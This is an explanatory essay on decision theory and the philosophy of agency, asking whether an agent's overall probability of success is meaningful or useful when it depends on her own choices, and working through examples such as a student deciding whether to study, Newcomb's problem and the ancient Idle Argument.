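# Is the probability of success a meaningful quantity when it depends on your own actions?

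## What does it mean for a probability of success to depend on what you do?

The probability of success of an undertaking is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the undertaking is to reach its goal. Surgeons quote such numbers to patients before an operation, and investors attach them to young companies. A patient can do little to change the probability once the operation begins, but a founder's decisions over the next few years will largely determine whether her company survives. When she asks how likely she is to succeed, the answer depends partly on what she will do. Some philosophers, and some people who work on large risks, conclude that her question is confused, or at least a bad one to ask. The dispute falls between decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty, and the philosophy of agency, the study of what it is to decide and to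 act.

In this dispute, probability mostly means a person's degree of belief in a claim, which philosophers call a *credence* and express as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 1 in rain tomorrow is certain it will rain, and someone with credence 0 is certain it won't. Two people can have different credences in the same claim without either making a mistake, since they may have different evidence. A credence is also weaker than a prediction. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, the philosopher Alan Hájek points out that he gives each of a million lottery tickets one chance in a million of winning without making any prediction about the winner.

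### The student and the exam

Suppose a student has an exam tomorrow. She will pass with probability 0.8 if she studies tonight and 0.3 if she does not. A friend who knows her habits thinks it 60% likely that she will study.

An *option* is an action that the agent can now choose to perform. The student has two options, to study or not to study. Real students have more, but including them would only make the calculations longer. Each option has a *conditional probability of success*, which is the probability of success given that she takes that option. In symbols, P(pass | study) = 0.8 and P(pass | not study) = 0.3, where the upright bar means "given". Neither probability depends on how likely she is to study. The 0.8 describes how likely a student like her is to pass the exam if she spends the evening studying, and it is still correct if she doesn't.

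Neither probability is 0 or 1. She may study and be tested on the one topic she skipped, or not study and get lucky. Her probability of success can therefore depend on what she does even though her actions don't fully determine the outcome.

The friend wants a single probability that she will pass. He can use the *law of total probability* to calculate it by multiplying her probability of passing under each option by the probability that she takes that option, then adding up the results.

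P(pass) = P(study) × P(pass | study) + P(not study) × P(pass | not study)

P(pass) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60

It may help to picture a hundred evenings like this one, which turn out exactly as the friend's numbers would lead him to expect.

| | She passes | She fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She studies | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| She does not study | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

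The 0.60 is the *overall probability of success*, which doesn't assume that she takes either option. It is the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each option is. The friend's credence that she will study is also 0.6, but only by coincidence. The *difference made* is how much the probability of success changes when she takes one option rather than the other, which here is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

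A little algebra shows how the quantities fit together. The friend's sum is the same as

P(pass) = 0.3 + 0.5 × P(study).

If a speaker is sure the student won't study, her probability of passing is 0.3, and it rises towards 0.8 as the speaker becomes more confident that she will. Her mother, who thinks she is 90% likely to study, arrives at 0.75, while her flatmate, who thinks she is 20% likely to study, arrives at 0.40. They agree about the exam and how much studying would help, and their estimates differ only because they disagree about how likely she is to study.

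The same algebra gives "depend" an exact meaning. The probability of success depends on what she does if her probability of passing when she studies differs from her probability of passing when she doesn't. If she had a 0.6 probability of passing whether she studied or not, the friend, the mother and the flatmate would all have said 0.60, however likely each thought she was to study.

This dependence is easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he does better not to study. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student puts the same argument in a table, with one column for passing and one for failing, and finds that taking the evening off is better in both. Her mistake is to treat whether she will pass as already settled, when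 studying helps determine it. The textbook therefore requires that the states heading the columns be independent of the acts.

Textbooks usually define the conditional probability P(pass | study) as the probability that the student studies and passes, divided by the probability that she studies. The table gives 48/60, or 0.8. But someone certain that she will not study would have to divide by zero, and someone with no credence about whether she will study would have nothing to divide by. Hájek has long argued against the ratio as a definition for reasons of this kind, and prefers to take conditional probabilities as basic. The exam example follows him and treats the 0.8 and the 0.3 as basic, so anyone can use them before forming a view on what the student will do.

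### The same number from two speakers

The friend's 0.60 is a legitimate probability. He has watched the student through several terms and knows roughly how often she gets down to work, so his evidence about her is of the same kind as his evidence about the exam. He can use the number to decide, for instance, whether to book a table for a celebration. He can also test such forecasts in bulk. If he says 0.60 before many such exams and the students pass about six times in ten, his forecasts are well calibrated. Even the philosophers most suspicious of probabilities for actions don't object to his forecast. As Hájek describes their view, other people may well be able to assign credences to what an agent will choose, and the problem arises only when agents assign credences to their own choices.

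The student, still undecided at seven in the evening, could also say that she has a 60% chance of passing. To get that figure from the two conditional probabilities, she needs a credence of 0.6 that she will study tonight. This is an *option-credence*, an agent's credence that she will choose a given option, held while she is still deciding. She could justify it by pointing to her record, just as her friend does, but that sounds evasive. Her friend has to find out whether she studies tonight, whereas she has to settle it herself. She can do so by opening the book, which makes the 60% figure out of date and raises her chance of passing to 0.8.

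*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives a sharper example. A friend has come into some money and says he will gamble it away. When reminded of the better uses he has for it, he agrees that they are better. He says he was only predicting what he will do, not saying what he ought to do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His evidence may be excellent, but it seems wrong for him to speculate about his own conduct as though it were not his to decide. The paper likens this to Sartre's bad faith, a refusal to take responsibility for oneself. It would be hasty to conclude that people should never predict their own actions, and the paper says only that the case might at first incline us to think so.

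The student's remark is less odd than the gambler's, but it is odd for the same reason. Her 0.60 mixes two kinds of uncertainty. One is about the exam, such as which questions will come up, how she will sleep, and how strict the marker is. Neither she nor her friend can remove that uncertainty by making a decision. The other is about her own choice, and it lasts only until she decides. The mixture is harmless when her friend says 0.60, because he controls neither the exam nor her choice, but when she says it, she is partly forecasting the very choice she is making. The remark is odd only while she is choosing, so she could have said 0.60 without any oddness a month ago, when the exam was far off and she had no decision to make.

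She can avoid the oddness by giving two probabilities instead, 0.8 if she studies and 0.3 if she does not. She then states everything she believes about the exam without predicting whether she will study.

### Learning that something happened and making it happen

The meaning of the 0.8 and the 0.3 also depends on whether the action is something you learn about or something set from outside. Effective Altruism Concepts' *causal and evidential approaches* gives the example of a person who learns that a friend is in a hospital. She becomes more confident that the friend has a broken leg, though she doesn't think the hospital broke it. If she drove a perfectly healthy friend there herself, she would have no reason to expect a broken leg. An *intervention*, written do(action), sets an action from outside, as she does when she drives her friend to the hospital. The probability of an outcome after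 an intervention can differ from its probability after learning only that the action occurred.

Such a gap can easily arise with exams. Learning that a student studied last night also suggests that she is diligent and probably went to the lectures, which would have helped her anyway. The running example excludes this complication by stipulating that its probabilities, 0.8 and 0.3, hold whether someone learns that the student has studied or brings it about that she does, so studying causes the whole difference of 0.5.

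### Three charges against the number

People who object to a probability of success that depends on one's own actions may have any of three complaints, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

The most radical complaint is that the student cannot rationally hold the overall probability at all. In a 1977 passage that Hájek quotes and rejects, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to credit a person with "subjective probabilities for things which are under his control". Spohn was writing about choices, and passing an exam is not a choice, but the complaint extends to passing if the student accepts the 0.8 and the 0.3. If she also holds a credence of 0.60 in passing, these numbers imply a credence of (0.60 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.6 that she will study. If she cannot rationally hold that credence, she must give up the overall probability too. The exception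 is a case where her choice made no difference to her chance of passing. The calculation would then divide by zero, and the overall probability would imply nothing about whether she will study. The complaint does not affect her two conditional probabilities or anything her friend says. Whether it is sound depends on whether a person can treat an action as a live option and at the same time assign a probability to doing it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* opens with this question, and philosophers remain divided on it.

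A second complaint is that even if the student can assign a probability to passing, it doesn't help her decide whether to spend the evening studying. Her probability could be 0.60 whether studying adds 0.5 to her chances or nothing. It also changes when her opinion of her own diligence changes, even if the exam and the value of studying stay the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this complaint about P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He says in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that "you want action-conditional doom". Unlike the charge of irrationality, this complaint also applies to other people's estimates of her chances. If the student tried to plan her evening using her friend's 0.60, she would have the same difficulty as if she had worked it out herself.

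The remaining objection is that stating the number changes behaviour for the worse. Suppose the flatmate tells the student she has a 40% chance. She takes this as a verdict, goes to bed, and now has a 30% chance. An encouraging number could also lower her chance, if her mother's 75% persuaded her that she could safely take the night off. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, complains that people at AI companies use "probability of doom" fatalistically, as though their own choices could not change the outcome, and he considers the phrase hazardous to anyone who thinks with it. This objection could hold even if the number is rational, and accurate when someone says it. Because the objection is about how people respond to hearing a probability, testing it requires evidence about their behaviour, which analysing the student's arithmetic cannot provide.

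## Which probabilities do you need in order to choose?

Decision theorists usually tell an agent to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much she wants it. To find an option's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that option, and adds up the results.

Suppose passing is worth 100 to the student and failing is worth 0, and an evening of study subtracts 20 from either value. She already has the two probabilities of passing, 0.8 if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't.

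EU(study) = 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60

EU(not study) = 0.3 × 100 = 30

She should study. The 0.60 that her friend calculated appears in neither line, and neither does his credence that she will study.

Now suppose she faces an aptitude test that nobody can revise for. Her probability of passing is 0.6 whether she studies or not, and the utilities are the same as before.

EU(study) = 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40

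EU(not study) = 0.6 × 100 = 60

This time she should take the evening off, although her friend's number is 0.60 in both cases.

### Why the overall probability drops out

The result doesn't depend on the figures. Write *a* for the probability of success if the agent acts, *b* for the probability if she doesn't, V for the value of success and *c* for the cost of acting. Then

EU(act) − EU(not act) = (a × V − c) − b × V = (a − b) × V − c.

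A person should act when the amount that acting adds to the probability of success, multiplied by the value of success, is greater than the cost of acting. For the student, studying costs 20 and passing is worth 100, so studying has to add more than 0.2 to her chance of passing. It adds 0.5 on the exam and nothing on the aptitude test.

The overall probability also depends on the credence that she will study, which the comparison doesn't use. Her mother's 0.75 and her flatmate's 0.40 are therefore both consistent with advising her to study.

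With more than two options, each option has its own conditional probability of success, and the overall probability lies somewhere between the lowest and the highest of them. Even an extreme overall probability therefore says little about which option to choose. For example, a driver may be right that she will almost certainly get home safely, but most of that safety depends on her watching the road, so she would be foolish to conclude that she could stop watching it.

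The student's calculation is simple because studying lowers her payoff by 20 whether she passes or fails. If passing after studying pleased her less than passing by luck, she would need both conditional probabilities, not just the difference between them. She still wouldn't need her overall probability of passing.

### Savage, Jeffrey and the causal theorists

The main versions of decision theory disagree about how to represent the way outcomes depend on acts. The statistician Leonard Savage set the pattern for most later work in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his framework, *states* are the ways the world might be, *consequences* are what might happen to the agent, and an *act* assigns a consequence to each state. He assigned probabilities only to states, so each state has the same probability whichever act the agent is considering.

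This goes wrong if the student, like the one in the textbook, takes "I pass" and "I fail" as her states. She would then use the overall probability of passing, 0.60, for both acts. Studying would have an expected value of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × (−20) = 40, and not studying would have one of 60. These are the same results as for the aptitude test, because using the overall probability as the probability of a state treats the exam as if she couldn't prepare for it.

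She can fix the table by using states that describe how the result depends on her studying, leaving out the unlikely case in which studying would make her fail.

| State | Probability | Utility if she studies | Utility if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pass either way | 0.3 | 80 | 100 |
| She would pass only if she studied | 0.5 | 80 | 0 |
| She would fail either way | 0.2 | −20 | 0 |

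The expected value of studying is now 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 80 − 0.2 × 20 = 60, and that of not studying is 0.3 × 100 = 30, as they should be. Nothing she does tonight changes which of the three states she is in. Each state's description now specifies how the outcome depends on her action, so the probabilities no longer have to. The philosopher David Lewis called such states *dependency hypotheses*.

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey dropped the requirement that states be independent of acts and weighted each outcome by P(outcome | act), as in the sums at the start. His theory, now usually called *evidential decision theory*, ranks an option by how good the news would be that the agent had taken it. Jeffrey also let agents assign probabilities to their own acts. Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi would forbid this, and Liu (2013), in *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games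 with Indeterminate Probabilities*, counts Savage on their side. But the value of an option in Jeffrey's theory depends only on probabilities conditional on that option, so comparing options does not use the probabilities agents assign to their own acts.

*Causal decision theory* replaces P(outcome | act) with the probability that the act would bring the outcome about. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) used the probability of a conditional statement, "if I were to do this, that would happen". Lewis (1981) averaged over dependency hypotheses, much as in the repaired table, and James Joyce (1999) used the probability of an outcome on the supposition that the agent performs the act. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who favours the causal theory, loosely describes the common idea as asking, for each act, how good the world would be if you chose it, though he says he worries about how to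 spell this out exactly.

On the student's exam, all these theories give 60 for studying and 30 for not studying, because studying causes the whole difference between 0.8 and 0.3.

### Newcomb's problem

Jeffrey's theory and the causal theory differ when an act is evidence for something it doesn't cause. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*. A woman faces a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted she would take both. Suppose its predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make.

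Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of the million given each choice.

Closed box only: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

A causal theorist holds that nothing she does now can change whether the box is full, so she must use the same probability *p* that it is full for both options.

Closed box only: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

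Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. If success means getting the million, taking only the closed box raises the probability of success by 0.8 according to evidential decision theory, but doesn't change it according to causal decision theory.

The usual argument for taking one box is that people who do so tend to end up rich. Schwarz supports taking both by imagining a friend who has looked inside the closed box. Whatever she saw, she would advise you to take both, so you know her advice before she gives it. Schwarz finds two-boxing clearly right, but philosophers are still divided. Some have argued that people deciding what to do should not treat their acts as evidence about the past, in which case Jeffrey's formula also recommends taking both boxes. It is unclear how often people face such a choice in real life. Arif Ahmed, who wrote a book defending evidential decision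 theory, rejects most of the proposed examples and, by Schwarz's account, accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people separately decide whether to cooperate.

The dispute doesn't show that you need the overall probability of success in order to choose. In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist's *p* is that probability, and it equals 0.5 if she is equally likely to take one box or both. But *p* appears in both causal sums and cancels when she subtracts one from the other.

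Gibbard and Harper also described a case that is harder for the causal theory. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city it predicted he would choose. Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time. If he is 80% confident that he will go to Damascus, his probability that Death is there is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The causal calculation therefore gives him a 0.74 chance of surviving in Aleppo and a 0.26 chance in Damascus. If he becomes 80% confident that he will go to Aleppo instead, the figures swap. So, at least for causal theorists, an option-credence does affect the comparison here. But his overall probability of surviving is 0.1 whichever city he expects to choose, so it still gives him no reason to prefer either one.

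A similar but more ordinary mistake is to take a conditional probability from a better-informed chooser and apply it to oneself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, so in a record of her choices P(prize | box 1) = 1. A machine trained on that record, but not told where the prize is, picks a box at random. If it treats its pick as though the expert had made it, it assigns the prize a probability of 1. Its real chance is one half, which is P(prize | do(box 1)). Evidential theorists can agree, because if the machine's information includes the fact that it picked at random, its pick is not evidence of where the prize is. Forecasts conditional on other people's decisions can go wrong in the same way.

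Ortega and colleagues add that engineers who design control systems avoid the problem by leaving the controller out of the probabilistic model. Each action selects one probability distribution from a family of them, and the actions themselves have no probabilities. The model therefore has a P(success | action) for every action but no overall probability of success, and engineers still use it to choose actions.

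### Bets on events that you can influence

Savage's followers measure how probable someone thinks an event is by finding a bet with known odds, such as one on a roulette wheel, that she likes exactly as much as a bet on the event. In the 1950s, the economist Jacques Drèze began asking what happens to this method when she can influence the event. In *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, Drèze (1987) gives the example of an archer in an Olympic contest who would be equally happy to receive $100 if he wins, if he loses, or if a coin lands heads. By the usual reasoning, he thinks he has an even chance of winning. But if he were offered $100,000 for losing, he might miss on purpose.

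Economists call this *moral hazard*, a term from insurance. Someone who can insure her house for more than it is worth has less reason to be careful with matches, so the policy changes the probability of fire that the insurer used to price it. *Optimism, overconfidence, and moral hazard* (2023) describes the standard economic model, in which each level of effort has a cost and its own probability distribution over results, and the agent picks the effort that suits the contract she has been offered.

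The student's case shows how this affects betting rates. Suppose someone offers to sell her a ticket that pays a prize if she passes, and she now cares about passing only for the prize. An evening's study is still as bad for her as losing 20 in money. The most she would pay for the ticket is its value to her under the better of her two options.

| Prize for passing | Worth if she doesn't study | Worth if she studies | Highest price | Betting rate |
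|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 60 | 140 | 140 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 780 | 780 | 0.78 |

Her betting rate rises from 0.30 to 0.78, while her beliefs about the exam stay at 0.8 and 0.3. She would study for every prize except the smallest, and the effort of an evening's work matters less as the prize grows. An observer who took any one of these rates as her probability of passing would be measuring a mixture of her beliefs, how much she minds the effort, and how much he had offered.

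Drèze built his own theory for a simpler situation, in which influencing the event costs nothing. He treated a preference about the timing of a coin toss as a sign of moral hazard. The archer is told that a coin toss will decide whether he gets $100,000 for winning the contest or for losing it. If he can't or won't influence the contest, he has no reason to care whether the coin is tossed before or after it. If he wants it tossed before, he presumably plans to try to win or lose depending on how it lands.

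The same test applies to the student if she now loses nothing by studying. Her chance of passing ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 depending on how much she studies, and a fair coin toss decides whether she wins a prize of 100 for passing or for failing. If she sees the result before the exam, she studies hard when the prize is for passing and can expect 80. When the prize is for failing, she doesn't study and can expect 70, because her chance of failing is then 0.7. Her average over the two cases is 75. If the coin is tossed after the exam, she has an even chance of winning however much she studied, so she can expect 50. Knowing the result before the exam is therefore worth up to 25 to her.

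Anscombe and Aumann, whose 1963 version of Savage's theory Drèze adapted, had assumed that people are indifferent to the timing. Drèze replaced this with the weaker assumption that nobody strictly prefers the later toss. Together with some further conditions on preference, it leads to a theorem. A person who satisfies the conditions behaves as though she had a whole set of probability distributions to choose from, and valued each bet by the distribution in the set that makes it worth most:

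Value of a bet = the maximum, over all *p* in the set, of Σ p(state) × u(prize in that state).

Here Σ means "add up over all the states" and *u* is her utility for the prize. If the set has only one member, she can't influence anything, and the theory reduces to Savage's. If it has several, her betting rates needn't behave like probabilities. The student's rates are 0.80 for passing and 0.70 for failing, which add up to 1.5, whereas under a single probability distribution they would add up to 1. This isn't irrational, because she wouldn't pay 150 for both tickets together. With both, she would receive 100 whether she passed or failed, so she would have no reason to influence the result.

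Drèze recognised that the theory leaves some cases out. In a footnote he mentions a nervous archer whose aim gets worse as the stakes rise. The stakes affect what the archer is able to do, as well as what he chooses to do.

In Drèze's original theory, an observer sees only the bets people choose. The economist Edi Karni extended the theory so that the observer sees their actions too. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni 2008), people choose an action and a bet together, and can wait for information first. For example, a man who learns his cholesterol level may then choose both a diet and a health insurance policy. The diet is an action that changes his risk of a heart attack, and the policy is in effect a bet on his health. Karni's theory gives him a separate probability of each state of health for each action he might take.

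Karni wanted to measure beliefs as well as explain choices. He argues that Savage's method doesn't determine a person's probabilities even when she has no influence over events, because her choices reveal only the product of probability and utility. If she pays a lot for a bet on rain, she may think rain likely, or she may value money more when it rains. In a later paper, Drèze gives a reason to separate the two: people often say that medical decisions should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities. He hoped that a person's influence over events would help to separate them. A sailor crossing from Bermuda to the Azores can't affect whether he meets a storm, but taking on a volunteer crew would make a storm less likely to break his mast. An observer who compares the bets he accepts with and without a crew learns something about his utilities that bets made under only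 one of those actions could not reveal.

Jean Baccelli doubts that this recovers what a person believes about the world. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019) describes a manager who bets on whether one of her employees gets promoted. The observer doesn't know that the decision is hers. If she gets $100 when the employee isn't promoted, she won't care whether a promotion would pay her $50 or nothing, since she will refuse the promotion and collect the $100. The observer might conclude that she thinks the promotion impossible. Yet if she gets only $50 when the employee isn't promoted, she will strongly prefer a bet that pays $100 for a promotion to one that pays nothing for it. Baccelli proves that, when influence is free, such a person's bets look exactly like those of an optimist with no influence, who can't decide between several probability distributions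 and always assumes the most favourable one.

Baccelli has a further objection, which applies even when the bets determine the whole set. Each probability in the set is what the agent expects given one way of using her influence, so it mixes her beliefs about the world with beliefs about her own powers. An observer who wanted to use her beliefs in his own decisions would need to separate the two, and Baccelli sees no general way to do so when her actions are hidden. I think this is a serious problem for economists trying to measure belief from outside. It matters much less to the person choosing, who knows which actions are open to her and needs to know only what each would lead to. As Baccelli points out, a probability that depends on an action is not a probability of the action. Drèze and Karni can therefore explain how people choose under moral hazard without contradicting Spohn.

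### The Idle Argument

Long before anyone had a theory of probability, philosophers argued about a piece of reasoning that uses one forecast for every option. Cicero, in *On Fate*, reports it as an argument about illness:

1. If it is your fate to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
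3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Greeks called it the *Idle Argument* because anyone it convinced might give up doing anything, as *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) explains.

In terms of probability, the problem is the phrase "whether or not". Suppose a patient has a 0.9 chance of recovery with a doctor and 0.4 without, and her family think it 80% likely that she will call one. Their overall probability that she recovers is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Much of that 0.80 comes from their expectation that she will call. If she takes it as her chance both with and without a doctor, she will conclude that the doctor makes no difference and that even a small fee is wasted.

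The argument fails even if her recovery is certain. Suppose the family are sure that she will call a doctor and that the doctor will cure her. They then give her recovery a probability of 1. They can still believe that she would have only a 0.4 chance without a doctor, because that belief is about a case they are sure won't happen. The first premise depends on inferring "you would recover whatever you did" from "you will recover", which doesn't follow.

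The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, gave much the same answer without the numbers. He said that some events are *co-fated*: if it is your fate to recover, it may also be your fate to call the doctor who cures you. Keith Seddon, a scholar of the Stoics quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, objects that this doesn't make the patient free, because her call is as fated as her recovery. He may be right about freedom, but the Idle Argument was supposed to show that calling the doctor is pointless, and the call isn't pointless if it leads to the cure, even if it was fated.

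Michael Dummett updated the argument in "Bringing About the Past" (1964), with a Londoner deciding whether to take shelter during an air raid. Either a bomb is going to kill him or it isn't. If it is, any precautions will be ineffective, and if it isn't, they will be superfluous, so he may as well stay where he is. The argument treats precautions as superfluous on the grounds that if he takes none, he won't be killed. Dummett replies that, in a weak sense, this follows from the fact that he is going to survive. But in that sense it doesn't show that precautions are superfluous, since he may be going to survive because he will take them.

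Survival rates can encourage the same mistake. Suppose nine in ten people on the Londoner's street go to the shelter, where 99% survive the raids, and the rest stay in bed, where 90% survive. The survival rate for the whole street is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.981, which is high because nearly everyone takes shelter. The Londoner might conclude from this rate that his bed is safe enough, but his chance of being killed there is 10%, about five times the street's average of 1.9%.

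The second charge against the overall probability, that it is no use for choosing, therefore holds for comparing options within one decision. The student deciding about tonight, the patient and the Londoner all need to know how likely success is under each option, and averaging those probabilities hides that information. But the charge doesn't apply to other people's decisions. When the student's friend decides whether to book a table for a celebration, his booking won't affect whether she passes. Her result is therefore a state of the world, and his 0.60 is the kind of probability that Savage's theory requires.

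## Can you assign a probability to your own choice while you are making it?

The first objection to the overall probability of success is that a person cannot rationally assign one while she is deciding what to do. The student's chance of passing is 0.3 + 0.5 × P(study), so if she cannot rationally assign a probability to studying, her overall probability of passing is undefined.

### What remains without option-credences

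If *q* is the missing credence, her probability of passing is 0.3 + 0.5*q*, which must lie between 0.3 and 0.8 because *q* lies between 0 and 1. Anyone who accepts the two conditional probabilities must put her chance of passing in this interval, whatever they think of her diligence. The interval for the patient wondering whether to call a doctor runs from 0.4 to 0.9, and the Londoner's runs from 0.90 to 0.99. The Londoner can therefore say that he will very probably survive the raid without a view on whether he will go to the shelter.

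Suppose an agent has two options and can't assign probabilities to which one she will choose. She can then say only that her probability of success lies in the interval between its values under each option. The width of that interval is the difference her choice makes, so the more influence she has, the less precise her estimate can be. If revision can't affect a student's result on an aptitude test, she can put her probability of success at 0.6 while she is still deciding whether to revise.

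On the exam, she can't say anything more precise than "between 0.3 and 0.8" without implying something about *q*. If she says that she will probably pass, meaning that her chance is above one half, then *q* must be above 0.4. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, puts the calculation that recovers an option-credence from an overall probability into general form, for any event E whose probability depends on whether the agent does A:

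P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

Anyone who forbids P(A) must therefore forbid P(E) too, and both Spohn and Levi accept this.

Rabinowicz also points out that *q* can return in another way. Suppose a tutor tells the student that, among people like her, 80% of those who pass had studied the night before, and 30% of those who fail had. This gives her a second equation, P(study) = 0.3 + 0.5 × P(pass). The only solution to the two equations is that both probabilities are 0.6. To avoid an option-credence, she would have to wait until she had decided before applying the tutor's figures to herself.

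Levi (2007) argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that no probability distribution over her options is permissible for her while she is choosing. On this view, she doesn't have even a vague opinion about which option she will take, so the interval is only the range of numbers consistent with the 0.8 and the 0.3, not a vague credence about whether she will pass.

### Deliberation crowds out prediction

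The slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" is Levi's, and Rabinowicz separates two theses that it might express. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she doesn't give them any probabilities at all. The weak thesis is more plausible, since someone who is already certain that she will study seems to have nothing left to decide. But the first charge needs the strong thesis, because the weak one only stops the student from giving exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.8 as her overall probability of success, and she can still give any number in between.

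Levi applies the strong thesis only to the choice that a person is making now. He allows her to predict other people's choices and her own choices at other times.

Spohn and Levi both argue from the connection between belief and betting. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain should pay up to 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, and up to 30 for one that pays 50. Spohn argued in 1977 that bets on one's own actions don't follow this pattern. For the student, studying is worth 60 and an evening off is worth 30. Suppose someone offers her a ticket that costs 60 and pays 100 if she takes the evening off. If she buys it and doesn't study, she gains 40, which makes the evening off worth 70, so she should accept. If the ticket instead costs 30 and pays 50, she gains only 20, which makes the evening off worth 50, so she should refuse. Both tickets cost 60% of the prize, but she should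 buy only the first. She should buy a ticket only if its net gain is more than 30, so she has no single betting rate for taking the evening off.

Rabinowicz, who works through a similar example, points out that the argument assumes she is sure she would take the evening off once she had bought the ticket. If she suspects that guilt would make her go back to studying, she may refuse even the first ticket. Spohn could respond by assuming she is certain that she will act rationally. But if she also knows which option is best, she is then certain which option she will take, and the argument for the strong thesis would contradict the weak thesis.

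### Levi's betting argument

Levi starts with a bet on the option the agent prefers. Suppose a ticket pays the student 10 if she studies. She can buy it or not, and study or not, so she has four combinations to choose from.

| | She studies | She doesn't study |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the ticket | 70 − price | 30 − price |
| She doesn't buy it | 60 | 30 |

The argument then has four steps.

1. At any price below 10, buying the ticket and studying is the best of the four combinations. At a price of exactly 10, it is as good as studying without the ticket. The most she would pay for a prize of 10 is therefore 10, which gives a betting rate of 1.
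2. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will study.
3. By the weak thesis, an action that she is certain not to take is not one of her options. Studying is therefore her only option.
4. The principles of rational choice now have nothing to rule out. They should tell her not to take the evening off, but the evening off is no longer among the things she can choose.

The reasoning applies to any decision in which the agent prefers some options to others. If it is sound, a rational person never has a bad option that she could reject, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by giving up option-credences.

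In his 2007 reply to Rabinowicz, he denies ever having shown that option-credences are incoherent. The student could assign 0.6 to studying, but the number would be "a useless epiphenomenon" for her deliberation. He adds that he always meant the argument to assume that credences equal betting rates, though he hadn't said so in the two places where he first gave it.

The supposition also affects the probability of success. A ticket that pays the student 10 if she passes offers too small a prize to change what she does. She prefers to study anyway, so the ticket is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, and her betting rate for passing is 0.8. If she disliked studying enough to prefer the evening off, her rate would be 0.3. Neither rate matches her friend's 0.60. Anyone who identifies credences with betting rates should therefore say that a rational chooser's probability of success is the conditional probability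 of success given the option she prefers. Nobody disputes that the student has this conditional probability.

### Whether the bet measures a belief

Rabinowicz replies that being willing to buy the ticket and study is different from being willing to buy the ticket. He compares the student to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who would be glad to swerve into the next lane and accelerate. If the motorist has any doubt that he will swerve, he should not accelerate. Similarly, a student who pays 10 for a ticket with a prize of 10 gains nothing if she studies and loses 10 if she doesn't, so the slightest doubt about studying should deter her from buying the ticket.

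According to Levi, the doubt can't arise. She can choose to both buy the ticket and study, and if she chooses that, she will do it. If she has to consider the bet on its own, then she isn't deciding whether to study, and he agrees that in that case she may have a credence about whether she will study.

Levi seems right that she can settle both questions at once, but the price she would then pay reflects the decision she makes when the ticket appears. It doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to study a minute earlier, when she was undecided and nobody had offered her anything. A bet can't measure a probability that it changes, even when no choice is involved. Hájek, for example, is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because he can picture himself still awake at five in the morning.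 The last section gave another reason to doubt that betting rates measure probabilities, since the student's rate for passing rose from 0.30 to 0.78 with the size of the prize, although her beliefs about the exam stayed the same.

Rabinowicz accepts that nobody has betting rates for the options she is choosing between. He concludes that credences are not always betting rates, whereas Levi concludes that credences about such options have no use. So they agree that if credences were betting rates, the strong thesis would be true. The evidence about bets counts against the claim that credences are betting rates, and without that claim the betting argument doesn't show that the student's 0.60 is irrational.

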